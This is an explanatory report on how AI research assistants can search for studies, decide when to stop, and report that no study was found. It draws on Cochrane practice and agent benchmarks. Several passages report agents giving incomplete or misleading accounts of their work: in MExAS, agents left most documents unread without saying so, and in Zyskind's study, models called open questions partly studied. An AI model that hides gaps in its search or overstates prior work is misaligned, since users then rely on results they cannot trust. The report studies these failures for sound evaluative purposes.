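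The losses for medical trials can be combined roughly. Of 100 trials like those that Speich and colleagues followed, 72 would have a journal article. If OpenAlex has 98 per cent of these articles and a search as good as the one in March 2025 finds 96 per cent of those, about 67 remain, and an assistant limited to open access could read about 52 of them in full. The percentages come from different groups of studies and experts ran the search, so an assistant's real numbers could be much lower. The 15 trials behind a paywall are the least serious loss, since a title and abstract are usually enough to show that a study exists. An assistant that can't open such a paper should list it as a possible match rather than discard it for lack of details.

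Results of recent trials are harder to find because they take years to appear. Investigators in the California study had reported results in some form for 58 per cent of trials within two years of completion, and for 81 per cent within five. At that pace, about four in ten trials that finished in December 2024 would still have no reported results in December 2026. *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials* found no public results for 250 of 357 registered trials by October 2022, although some investigators had registered their trials less than a year earlier and may not have finished them.

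Indexing usually adds much less delay. Elicit, for example, updates its collection weekly, though there may be a short lag after a paper reaches its sources. But an index can also stop receiving papers from a source, as OpenAlex largely did with CNKI, and new papers from that source are then delayed indefinitely.

A language model's training data contains nothing from after a date called the *training cutoff*. A model with a January 2026 cutoff that answers from memory in December 2026 will miss nearly a year of publications. It may also have little information about papers from the last months before the cutoff, because few people had yet written about them. A search tool fixes this only if the model uses it and the index is current. Some tools deliberately exclude recent papers. Bragg and colleagues' search tools omit anything after a set date, such as 1 June 2025, so that new papers don't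 affect the benchmark. An agent could search that collection perfectly, find no trial and still be wrong to report that none existed in late 2026.

### Listing where the study could be

Before searching, the assistant can list the places where a relevant study might be, and afterwards mark which ones it covered. A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, does much of this. It reports that the reviewers searched PubMed, Europe PMC and OpenAlex on 8 September 2026, gives the number of records from each, and lists Embase, Scopus and Web of Science as databases they did not search separately.

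For the standing-desk trial, the list might look like this:

| Where the trial could be | Searched? | What the search could match |
|---|---|---|
| English-language journals | Yes, PubMed and Scopus | Titles, abstracts and subject headings |
| Trial registers | Yes, one register | Entries up to 3 December |
| The full text of a broader trial | Partly | Open-access papers that the assistant read |
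| Theses | No | |
| Aviation authorities' internal reports | No | |
| Chinese and other non-English journals | No | |
| Trials that finished in the last two years | Partly | Register entries, and any early papers |

The rows should be based on what the question requires. If the assistant lists only the tools it has, every row will be marked "yes". A question about a new drug needs rows for company trial results and for trial registers in several countries. A question about medieval trade needs rows for books and regional journals, and could leave out trial registers.

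The claim can then cover only the rows marked "yes". Here the assistant can say that it found no such trial in one register or in the titles, abstracts and subject headings indexed by PubMed and Scopus. It has no grounds to say that no aviation authority has run one.

The list also helps in deciding where to look next. In this case, the most promising place left is the aviation authorities' own reports, since nobody could run this trial without their cooperation.

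## When to stop searching, and what may have been missed

An assistant asked whether any trial has tested standing desks in air traffic controllers can stop searching once it finds one. If it finds none, it has no clear stopping point, because there is always another synonym, database or reference list to try.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) treats knowing when to stop as a separate ability that search agents need, alongside collecting facts and removing duplicates. It describes this ability as telling "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". Stopping too early was one of the failures of leading agents on the paper's benchmark of 900 questions in 17 fields. But every question comes with a set of correct answers, and an agent that says a single-answer question has no answer scores as fully incorrect. The benchmark can therefore catch an agent that gives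 up too soon, but it can't test whether an agent correctly recognises that no answer exists.

The simplest rule is to limit the number of searches. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that proposes research ideas, carries them out and drafts papers. One agent checks whether an idea is new. It reads the idea and the titles and abstracts found so far, then answers "new" or "not new", or requests another search of Semantic Scholar if it can't yet decide. If it reaches the maximum number of rounds without finding a relevant paper, it concludes that the idea is new.

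This rule is weak because the agent asks for another search only when it lacks the information to decide, yet if it still can't decide at the search limit, Denario returns the verdict "new". Ten badly worded queries would therefore lead to the same verdict as ten good ones. The developers limit the damage by keeping the novelty report out of the rest of the system, so that a person can judge it.

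The number of rounds is also a poor measure of how much an agent has searched. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) followed seven research agents round by round on three datasets. Recall typically rose in the first few rounds and then levelled off. As a run went on, the agents retrieved fewer new documents and more that they had already seen. In one example, an agent took 23 rounds to answer a question it could have answered after eight.

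Soudani and colleagues built a controller that tracks, among other things, the share of new documents in each round, and signals the agent to continue, change direction or stop. On one benchmark, it saved an average of 14 searches per question and slightly improved accuracy. For an assistant that has found no study, changing direction is usually better at first. A run of repeated documents shows that the current queries will find little more in this index, but the index could still contain a study described in different words.

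### Comparing what two searches found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If most of the second batch already have marks, the first catch probably included most of the fish. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) applied this method, called *capture-recapture*, to searches for studies.

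Suppose one search finds 20 studies and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The first search found 12 of the second's 15, or 80 per cent. If its 20 studies are also 80 per cent of all that exist, there are 25 in total. The two searches together found 23, so about two are missing.

If both searches find nothing, there is no overlap to measure, and the same calculation gives 0 × 0 / 0, which has no value. A version by Chapman, which *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses to estimate missed infections, avoids dividing by zero:

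total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of studies each search found, and m is the number that both found. For n₁ = 20, n₂ = 15 and m = 12, the formula gives 24.8. For two empty searches it gives 0, which looks like an estimate that no studies exist, but it would also give 0 if both searches had crashed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) turns a related estimator into a rule for ending a screening process, but any method of this family needs some found studies to compare.

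Capture-recapture can support the weaker claim that a type of study is rare. Ferrante di Ruffano, Davenport and colleagues (2012) used it in *A capture-recapture analysis* to argue that randomised trials of how diagnostic tests affect patients' outcomes are rare. But the estimate is too low if both searches miss the same studies. If 15 more studies exist in journals that neither search covers, the estimated total will still be 25.

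The false "open" labels on the Erdős problems show how fragile such estimates can be. The GPT-5 search found ten, which had presumably been corrected before Google's study found nine more, so the lack of overlap is uninformative. Ecologists have a method for similar cases, in which they remove the animals they catch instead of releasing them. It assumes that each search finds the same share of what is left. If N is the original number of false labels, then 10 / N = 9 / (N − 10), which gives N = 100, or about 14 per cent of the list. But the estimate would have been 50 if the second search had found eight, and 20 if it had found five. The two searches also worked very differently, so the estimate of 100 deserves little weight.

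### Sampling the records that nobody has read

A broad search for the standing-desk trial might return 5,000 records. Suppose the assistant reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. If a share *r* of the records is relevant, the chance that all 300 are irrelevant is about (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 1 per cent, so the assistant can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the records are relevant.

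A well-known shortcut for this calculation puts the 95 per cent upper bound on an event's frequency at roughly 3/n after *n* cases with no event. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a paper on checking high-recall searches, cites the standard medical reference for the shortcut, a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on how to interpret zero counts.

With 5,000 records, a bound of 1 per cent still allows up to 50 relevant ones, and one is enough to refute the claim that no study exists. The table shows how likely a random sample is to include at least one relevant record.

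| Records read, out of 5,000 | If 1 is relevant | If 10 are relevant | If 50 are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | 46% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 2,500 | 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 4,750 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

When only one record is relevant, the assistant's chance of finding it equals the share of the pile it reads, so a 95 per cent chance requires reading 95 per cent of the records. Finding nothing relevant in a sample of 300 is good evidence that the pile doesn't contain 50 relevant trials. But if the probability that it contains a single relevant trial was 30 per cent before the sample, it is still 29 per cent afterwards.

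### What statistical stopping rules guarantee

Reviewers with thousands of records to screen often use software that ranks the records by likely relevance. A reviewer judges a few records, the software uses those judgements to predict which others are relevant, and the reviewer reads the most promising ones next. Most of the relevant records tend to appear early, so reviewers may be tempted to stop before reading the rest.

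Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, offer a rule for doing this with a known risk. The reviewer chooses a target, such as finding 95 per cent of the relevant records. At some point they leave the ranking and read the remaining records in random order. Let *r* be the number of relevant records found so far, r₀ the number found before the random reading began, and τ the target. If the reviewer has not yet reached the target, the unread pile must have contained at least K relevant records when the random reading began, where

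K = r/τ − r₀ + 1, rounded down

The rule then gives the probability of finding as few relevant records as the reviewer did if there had been K of them. The reviewer can stop when this probability falls below 5 per cent.

The work this takes depends heavily on K. One test collection had 5,999 records, 47 of them relevant. When the reviewer had found 45 of these, 5,029 records were unread and K was 3. To rule out that three relevant records remained, the reviewer would have to read about 63 per cent of the unread records, some 3,200, and find none relevant. In another collection, K was 13 with 3,369 records unread, and reading about 700 would have been enough.

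If the reviewer has found nothing, r and r₀ are both zero and K is 1. The probability in the rule then equals the unread share of the pile, which falls below 5 per cent only when the reviewer has read more than 95 per cent of it. The rule still works for an empty search, but it saves almost no reading.

When studies do exist, the rule works as claimed. On 21 collections, with 100 simulated runs on each, it missed its target in 3.3 per cent of cases and saved 15 per cent of the reading on average. A variant that treats the ranked records as a random sample saved 17 per cent and missed the target in about 1 per cent of cases. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row, a popular shortcut, saved 41 per cent but missed the target in 39 per cent of cases. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen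 and colleagues, 2024) adds that in the worst 5 per cent of runs on some collections, this shortcut found only about half of the relevant records, or fewer.

Waiting for a longer run of irrelevant records before stopping doesn't reliably fix the problem. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, simulated 35,000 screenings with ASReview, a free ranking program, on the records of five published reviews. The last relevant record appeared on average after 2.9 per cent of the records in one review and 76.9 per cent in another. To avoid missing anything, a reviewer would have had to read through a run of irrelevant records averaging 2 per cent of the total in one review and 31 per cent in another, and couldn't have known in advance how long a run to allow. They also describe a real review that stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row, having screened about 2,900 of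 35,353. Its reviewers later checked reference lists and found more relevant studies that had been among the unread records.

When a search has found no relevant records, the software's ranking is less reliable because it has no relevant examples to learn from. An assistant can supply near matches, such as the call-centre trials, but the software may then rank papers that resemble those trials above one that answers the question.

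Callaghan and colleagues recommend that a stopping rule state its recall target and confidence, and that it not depend on settings that users cannot choose well without already knowing the results. However, *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that had let software exclude records unread and found that 57 did not give their stopping rule.

Even a good stopping rule covers only the records that the search returned. If a query retrieves 80 per cent of the existing studies and the reviewer finds 95 per cent of those, overall recall is 76 per cent. A 95 per cent target is also better suited to a review that pools many trials than to a claim that no trials exist, because a single trial in the other 5 per cent would refute that claim.

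Some newer rules stop the search once there is enough evidence to make a decision, instead of at a recall target. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) study the question of whether a diagnostic test is accurate enough to use. Their better method stops once the 95 per cent confidence interval for the test's accuracy lies entirely above or below the user's threshold. In 93 to 97 per cent of 135 such questions, depending on the measure of accuracy, it led to the same decision as the full evidence. It found less than half of the relevant studies and left about three-quarters or more of the records unread.

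If there are no studies, this method can't produce an estimate or an interval, so it never stops early and the reader has to go through the whole collection. Fletcher and Stevenson treat continuing as correct when the evidence is insufficient, and note that sometimes even the whole collection can't meet the user's need. Both the recall rule and the decision rule therefore lead to reading nearly everything when there is nothing to find.

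### How well agents search a whole collection

Language models have made it practical to read every document. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, tested whether leading agents do so when a task requires it. They assembled ten collections in fact-checking, programming, law and medicine, each containing 4,676 to 290,956 documents. In each collection, the agent had to find every document of a given kind, such as all papers reporting a particular drug reaction or all statements contradicted by the accompanying passage. Between 3.7 and 8.4 per cent of the documents qualified. The team drew ten random halves of each collection, which made 100 tasks per agent.

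GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's software that lets a model write and run code, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code. The team also built a simple baseline in which the much cheaper GPT-6-Luna read every document in batches of up to 20. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are, and the cost covers one run on each of the ten collections.

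| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost | Final messages admitting that the search may be incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 56.4% | $36 | 6 of 100 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 61.0% | $173 | 10 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 64.4% | $317 | 72 of 100 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 54.5% | $29 | Not assessed |

The agents could recognise relevant documents when given them. Zhang and colleagues also sampled 100 documents from each collection, half of them relevant, and asked the agents only to classify them. All three agents scored an F1 of 93 or 94 per cent. F1 was higher on the samples partly because precision is easier to achieve when half of the documents are relevant. But recall doesn't depend on that proportion, and it fell from about 93 per cent on the samples to between 63 and 82 per cent on the collections.

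The Codex agents missed documents mainly because they never read them. On the largest collection, GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 of the 290,956 documents, wrote rules to detect contradictions from negations, numbers and dates, and ran the rules on every document. It never saw almost 99 per cent of the documents, and it found 18 per cent of the contradictions. Opus 5.5 divided the same collection into 179 parts, had copies of a smaller model read them, and found 80 per cent. In the Codex agents' runs on this and two legal collections, the model had never seen 84 to 98 per cent of the documents it missed.

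Recall was lower on larger collections. GPT-6.1-Sol's average recall was 80 per cent when it could search a tenth of each collection and 48 per cent when it could search the whole collection. Opus 5.5's fell only from 84 to 81 per cent. Recall measured on a small test collection can therefore be much higher than recall on a large one if the agent uses rules like these.

In 184 of their 200 runs, the Codex agents did not acknowledge in their final message that the search was incomplete. Some of the other 16 messages were very clear, such as one stating that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". Opus 5.5 said in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned only a limitation of its method. The prompts asked for a file of answers and did not ask how complete the search was, which may explain some of the missing warnings, but users seldom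 ask that either.

All the tasks had hundreds or thousands of correct answers in the full collections, so MExAS doesn't test what an agent does when there are none. But if a collection contained a single relevant document and an agent had a 63 per cent chance of finding it, the agent would return nothing 37 per cent of the time. If it then behaved as the Codex agents usually did, the user would receive an empty list with no sign that the agent had left most of the collection unread.

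The baseline is the most useful result for a report of absence. GPT-6-Luna achieved almost the same recall as Opus 5.5 at less than a tenth of the cost. The ten half-collections contained 246,892 documents, averaging about the length of a scientific abstract. At the same cost per document, an assistant could read all 5,000 abstracts from the standing-desk search for about 60 cents, so there is little reason to save money by reading only a random 300.

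The cheap model still missed about a fifth of the relevant documents, and its average precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one irrelevant document in 20. Some of those flags were probably correct, since another model checked 1,000 supposed false alarms by the three stronger agents and attributed 58.5 per cent of them to errors in the answer key. But if none of the 5,000 abstracts is relevant, the cheap model might still flag as many as 250. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger model check what the cheap one selects, which would remove most false alarms at modest cost but would not recover relevant documents the cheap model had rejected. To look for those, a different model could also read all the abstracts.

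### Testing a search on studies known to exist

Reading every retrieved record won't reveal a relevant study that the query missed, so the searcher also needs a known-item test, which checks whether the query finds studies already known to be relevant. The share it finds is usually called *relative recall*. *Optimizing literature search in systematic reviews* explains that calculating true recall requires knowing the total number of relevant records, which may be impossible, so researchers use the studies included in a published review in place of the full set.

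If a search finds 18 of 20 known studies, its estimated recall is 90 per cent. With so few studies, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 68 to 99 per cent. If the trial had a 30 per cent chance of existing before the search, finding nothing lowers that chance to 12 per cent with recall of 68 per cent, and to about half a per cent with recall of 99 per cent. Finding 90 of 100 known studies would narrow the interval to between 82 and 95 per cent.

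When nobody seems to have studied a question, the searcher has no known studies of it to test the search with, so has to use neighbouring studies. A search for standing desks AND air traffic controllers isn't meant to find trials of standing desks in call centres, so the searcher can test each half separately, using known trials of standing desks in any job for the first and known studies of controllers for the second. If each half finds 18 of its 20 studies and their misses are independent, the combined search would find about 81 per cent of the studies that match both. The known studies also need to come from a source other than the search being tested, such as the reference list of a review. If the searcher collected them with the same query in the same database, the search would find all of them, however many other studies it missed.

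Even a careful test probably overestimates the chance of finding the missing trial because, like the coverage figures for databases, it relies on studies that somebody has already found. Missed items can differ from found ones. Heinen, Goossen and Lunny report in *The optimal approach for retrieving systematic reviews was achieved when searching MEDLINE* that searching two databases and checking reference lists found 2,232 of 2,276 systematic reviews, or 98 per cent. Of the 44 missed, 34 were in journals from China, three were health agency reports, two were dissertations and one was a preprint. Somebody looking for a Chinese review should have much less confidence in that search than the 98 per cent suggests.

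For example, suppose 80 per cent of studies are easy to find and a search catches 95 per cent of them, while the other 20 per cent are hard to find and it catches 30 per cent of those. A known-item test with a representative mixture of studies would show a recall of 82 per cent. But if the user has already run a similar search and found nothing, any study that exists is probably a hard one, because the first search would have caught most of the easy ones. A second search then has only about a 44 per cent chance of finding it.

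The searcher can make the test more realistic by choosing known items that are easily missed, such as an old trial, a thesis, a paper with an unusual title, or one that people found only by following citations. A search that finds 18 of 20 well-cited papers but only two of ten easily missed ones mainly finds what the user would probably have found anyway. Each miss may reveal a synonym or database that the search left out. The searcher should then test the improved search on different studies, because finding the ones that prompted the changes doesn't show how well it finds others.

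### Deciding that the search is good enough

None of these methods shows when an empty search is complete, so the assistant has to decide whether another step is worth the effort. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises rules that certify a level of recall but ignore the effort needed to reach it.

The comparison can be rough. Suppose the probability that a standing-desk trial exists is still 4 per cent after the main search, and a search of theses and aviation authorities' reports would find half of the trials that the main search missed. The extra search then has a 2 per cent chance of finding one. For a researcher about to spend £100,000 on a trial that would be pointless if someone had already run it, the extra search is worth up to £2,000. For someone who is just curious, it may not be worth ten minutes. An assistant that doesn't know why the user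 is asking can do the quick steps, such as reading every retrieved abstract, and ask before starting the slow ones.

It is also best to choose the stopping rule before the search begins. A researcher who hopes to be first has a reason to stop while the search has found nothing, and an agent told to confirm that an idea is new may stop early too. For the standing-desk question, the assistant could commit in advance to searching named databases and a trial register, reading every record they return, and testing each half of the query on 20 known studies. If either half finds fewer than 18, it would revise the query and search again. It could also try the vocabulary of at least two other fields and stop only when those searches produce no new candidates. The threshold of 18 is somewhat arbitrary, but fixing it in advance prevents the assistant from lowering it to accept a convenient result.

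## How to word the report

After an assistant stops searching, it must tell the user what it found. Systematic reviewers have faced the same task for decades. If no study meets their criteria, they can publish an *empty review*, which describes the question and the search and states that no studies qualified.

*Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) counted 376 empty reviews among the 4,320 in Cochrane's database in August 2010, or 8.7 per cent. The share varied by field, from none of the Back group's 52 reviews to 27 per cent of those on cystic fibrosis and genetic disorders.

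Empty reviews seem to be rarer outside Cochrane. *Nature and reporting characteristics of UK health technology assessment systematic reviews* (Carroll and Kaltenthaler, 2018) reports that three of 45 Cochrane reviews from 2014 were empty (7 per cent), compared with four of 300 reviews in a general sample (1 per cent). One reason may be that Cochrane authors publish a protocol before they search, which makes it hard to drop a review quietly when the search finds nothing. Protocols were available for 98 per cent of the Cochrane reviews but only 16 per cent of the general sample.

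Most of the 376 empty reviews gave readers some idea of what the reviewers had rejected. On average they listed 9.6 excluded studies, and one listed 124. But 95 listed no excluded studies, and only 37 listed a study still in progress. Eighty-eight reviews (23 per cent) listed no studies as excluded, ongoing or awaiting assessment. Readers of those 88 can't tell whether the reviewers found no near matches or found several and didn't mention them.

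Yaffe and colleagues describe four ways an empty review might end. It might have no conclusion, or one based on the excluded studies, on other evidence, or on no evidence at all. They don't count how often each happens.

Many of the reviews were also old. Cochrane had first published 28 of them at least ten years earlier, and 56 had gone more than five years without an update. A finding of "no studies" in such a review describes the literature only up to the last search, so the date of that search belongs next to the finding.

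### One label for different results

In *Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing*, Moreal, Magro and colleagues (2026) screened 3,297 records for empty reviews in nursing and found 15. Only five had "empty" in the title. Other authors wrote "no eligible studies", "no results" or "no studies were included". The team accepted only reviews that their authors had explicitly described as empty, so it probably missed some, just as searchers miss studies with unusual wording. They recommend standard terms and a public register of empty reviews. An assistant could help in a small way by always using the same phrase, such as "no study found".

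The inconsistent labels matter less than the different situations they cover. The table shows four of the 15 reviews.

| Subject of the review | Records found | Read in full | Why the reviewers included none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed rest for pressure ulcers in wheelchair users | 73 | 0 | No randomised trials |
| Humidity in incubators for premature babies | 1,124 | 4 | The studies measured other outcomes, such as sleep, or did not compare humidity as the review required |
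| What student nurses learn from traditional clinical placements | 1,239 | 118 | Unvalidated measures, or students' perceptions in place of actual outcomes |
| Nurses' working conditions and performance, measured with one questionnaire | 15,108 | 68 | Researchers had used only part of the questionnaire, or reported too little |

An assistant can fairly tell a user that the reviewers found no trial of bed rest. But saying that nobody has studied what student nurses learn on placements would mislead the user, since the reviewers on that question read 118 papers in full and rejected them all, largely because of how researchers had measured the results.

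Moreal and colleagues distinguish three reasons for an empty review: no study exists, studies exist but the search missed them, or the criteria excluded the studies that do exist. The searcher can recognise the third from the list of rejected studies. The first two look the same to the searcher, but several of these reviews give reason to suspect that the search missed studies. Only the four Cochrane reviews had no language restriction, and the questionnaire review searched just two databases.

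### Do empty reviews help or mislead?

Supporters value empty reviews mainly as a record of gaps in the evidence. Some of the nursing reviewers argue that funders could use them to set priorities, and Yaffe and colleagues note that some countries may require a systematic review with a large grant application for a trial. A published empty review also saves the next researcher from repeating the search.

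Critics point out that reviewers can create a gap by setting narrow criteria. In one sample of eye-care reviews, a fifth were empty. *Outcome choice and definition in systematic reviews leads to few eligible studies* suggests that researchers may not have studied the topics of empty reviews yet, or may have published only observational studies, which Cochrane reviews typically exclude. A funder who doesn't notice that a review covered only randomised trials could pay for a "first" study when twenty non-randomised studies already exist. The University of Birmingham's *How empty are empty reviews?* adds that readers may dismiss an empty review as irrelevant, or misread it as evidence against the treatment.

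Both sides have a point, and much depends on whether the report includes the criteria and the rejected studies. A funder who sees "no randomised trials; 20 observational studies excluded" is unlikely to make that mistake. Some editors also try to prevent pointless empty reviews. Under the Cochrane Lung Cancer Group's *Empty reviews policy*, applicants who know of no trials must justify the topic before starting.

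Reviewers have argued more sharply over what to do with the rejected studies. Yaffe and colleagues trace the dispute to 2007, when Lang and colleagues complained that some empty reviews contained unsupported conclusions for practice, while others reported only that no eligible studies were found. They wanted empty reviews to include the findings of the ineligible studies. Green and colleagues replied that drawing conclusions from studies that don't meet a review's criteria increases the risk of bias and may mislead readers.

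The standing-desk question shows why Green's objection is reasonable. Suppose the assistant finds no trial in air traffic controllers but comes across two in call-centre staff, both reporting fewer errors. It wasn't looking for call-centre trials, so there may be five more that found no benefit. Reporting "standing desks reduce errors in similar jobs" would mean drawing a conclusion from two trials found by chance. But leaving the trials out would also be a mistake, because a researcher planning a trial in controllers would want to read them.

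Cochrane EPOC's *Reporting empty reviews and results from excluded studies* (2017) offers a compromise. Reviewers who expect to find little can plan from the start to look for other kinds of study as a secondary aim, with a separate search and criteria. If they haven't, they can still cautiously summarise the excluded studies they happened to find, provided they state that they did not review them systematically. An assistant can likewise name the nearest studies and explain how each differs from the question, without drawing a conclusion from them about the question.

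### What Cochrane's current guidance asks for

*Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook last updated in July 2026, sets out how to write a Cochrane review. It covers reviews in general, but much of it applies to a report that no studies exist.

Reviewers should say when no data were available for an outcome they had planned to examine. They should keep the main outcomes in the summary table even when nobody has measured them, so that readers can see the gap. They should also list any eligible studies still in progress and the excluded studies that readers are most likely to think eligible, with a reason for each exclusion. An assistant could adopt this last rule directly, since a user doesn't need to see every rejected record but would want to know why a study with a promising title was excluded.

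The chapter also advises authors to consider how their search could have missed studies, for example because of poor indexing or because they searched only bibliographic databases, rather than stress how comprehensive it was. Readers can't check a statement like "We conducted a comprehensive search", but if they read "we did not search theses", they know a specific place to look. Cumpston and colleagues also call statements such as "more research is needed" of little use, and ask authors to specify what kind of research.

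Cochrane reviews use GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is, and their wording may match the rating. "Probably reduces" can indicate moderate certainty and "may reduce" low certainty. With no studies, there is nothing to rate, and a reader who knows this convention would take "standing desks may reduce controllers' errors" to mean that weak evidence exists. The report should state that it found no studies of the effect and keep words like "probably" for the separate question of whether a study exists.

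### When the answer is less clear than the judgement behind it

Even when a language model correctly judges that nobody has studied a question, its wording can still suggest that somebody largely has. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) measured this with 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a machine-learning conference. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results, so the right answer was that the question was still open.

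Each of six systems answered every question twice, in separate sessions. In the first, the prompt asked whether anyone had already studied the question, as a researcher might before starting a project. In the second, the system received the papers it had retrieved in the first, so that both answers drew on the same evidence. It then had to answer YES or NO and give a probability that a study existed.

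Two other models then labelled each ordinary answer "studied", "open" or "hedged". An answer counted as open only if it said that nobody had studied the question and described earlier work consistently with that. It counted as hedged if it called the question partly studied, or if it called the question open but said that most of the work had been done in related papers.

Zyskind defines the *reporting gap* as the share of open questions that a system identifies as unstudied in a yes-or-no answer, minus the share it plainly identifies as open in an ordinary answer.

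| System | Judged unstudied | Plainly called open | Reporting gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

One research question was whether a handful of someone's past decisions helps a model predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6-Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open", and cited a paper on simulating users' privacy decisions. That paper tested other settings and used much more of each user's history. In the other session, Sol answered NO and put the probability that an earlier study existed at 30 per cent.

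Doubt about their own searches doesn't seem to be the main reason the models hedge. In a separate test on questions that Zyskind had constructed, the models often put the probability of an earlier study at 10 per cent or less. In 127 of 210 such cases, the ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question. When the models were given a question along with a paper that had already answered it, they said so clearly in 88 to 100 per cent of ordinary answers.

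More capable models had larger reporting gaps. Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers, and found that scores on a public index of capability had a correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy of the yes-or-no judgements and 0.81 with the reporting gap. Part of the correlation with the gap is arithmetic, since an older model that wrongly judges open questions to be studied can't have a large gap. But the share of the 40 conference questions that models plainly called open also fell as capability rose (correlation −0.75), so the stronger models' answers really were less clear. Among the 16 current models, the correlation between capability and the gap was weaker, at 0.59 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.89).

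### How the closest paper causes hedging

Much of the hedging came from overstating what related papers had done. Across the 40 conference questions, the ordinary answers contained 43 claims that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one core part. An independent check found 34 of these wrong, because the paper differed from the question in several parts. When Zyskind had the systems check the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of their 34 wrong claims, so they could evidently read the papers well enough and made most of the errors while composing an answer.

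Zyskind then tested whether the closest paper was responsible. He took published questions, changed one or two parts of each so that no known paper answered them, and gave the systems the original paper and three others on the same topic. The systems hedged in 61 per cent of their answers. When he replaced the original paper with another that shared only the topic, they hedged in 33 per cent. Astra's share fell from 70 to 18 per cent.

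The effect was much smaller for Anthropic's models. Hedging fell by 12 points for Sonnet and 5 for Fable, and rose by 2 for Opus. This may be because these models had memorised most of the papers that Zyskind had removed. Across all six systems, hedging appeared in 81 per cent of answers that named the missing paper from memory, compared with 17 per cent of the others.

Removing the closest paper reduced hedging less on the conference questions. The systems hedged in 43 per cent of answers without it and in 55 per cent when Zyskind removed a less related paper instead. The closest paper is therefore one of several causes of hedging. Hiding it from the user would be a poor remedy anyway, because it is usually the paper a researcher most needs to read.

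Users can also get plainer answers by changing their own wording, without waiting for developers. Of the phrasings that Zyskind tried on Astra and Sonnet, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps, at 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. "Novel" invites a discussion of how much a project would add, rather than whether anyone has done it. On 30 open questions from the constructed sets, asking instead which published studies had addressed the question, and what they had found, raised the share of plain answers from 3 to 80 per cent for Astra and from 47 to 90 per cent for Sonnet.

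A novelty score can't replace a verdict either. Zyskind paired 40 studied questions with open versions of them, withheld the papers that answered the studied ones, and asked the models to grade each question's novelty. The grades correctly ranked a random pair of one studied and one open question 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The models' stated probabilities that an earlier study existed ranked such pairs correctly 84 per cent of the time.

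### Rebuilding the answer from separate checks

Zyskind's remedy is to replace the model's freely written final answer with a fixed template. The template gives the model's separate yes-or-no judgement, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered, taken from the model's own check of that paper, and lists the other papers as related work. With this *rebuilt answer*, Astra plainly called 95 per cent of the 40 questions open, up from 8 per cent. When all six systems worked from the same lists of papers, the average rose from 52 to 92 per cent.

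Asking the model to begin with its judgement raised the average only from 52 to 63 per cent. The first sentence matched the separate judgement 91 per cent of the time, but the model then described earlier work as though that work had answered much of the question. The description of the closest paper therefore has to come from a separate check too, or it may contradict the opening.

The 95 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the template prints the judgement and the test measures whether the answer states it. Any mistakes in the judgement carry over to the answer. With shared papers, Opus's rebuilt answers called only 85 per cent of the questions open and Fable's only 82 per cent, exactly the shares that each model had judged unstudied. A template that always printed "nobody has studied this" would have scored 100 per cent on these 40 questions.

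A second test guards against that. On 30 studied and 30 open questions from the constructed sets, the template raised the share of answers that plainly gave the true status from 47 to 88 per cent for Astra and from 68 to 95 per cent for Sonnet. But Astra's answers to studied questions included the paper that answered them 93 per cent of the time, down from 100. This returned to 100 per cent when the model checked the full texts of the cited papers.

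It is not clear how much the clearer wording would change what researchers do. Zyskind used AI models as stand-ins for readers deciding whether to pursue a project. The models advised explaining how the project differed from earlier work 84 per cent of the time when the answer didn't plainly call the question open, and 23 per cent of the time when it did. But only one of 240 answers led a model to recommend dropping the project, and explaining what is new is sensible advice for almost any project. With rebuilt answers, one pair of models gave this advice about as often as before (49 per cent, down from 52), and another gave it much less often (39 per cent, down from 70).

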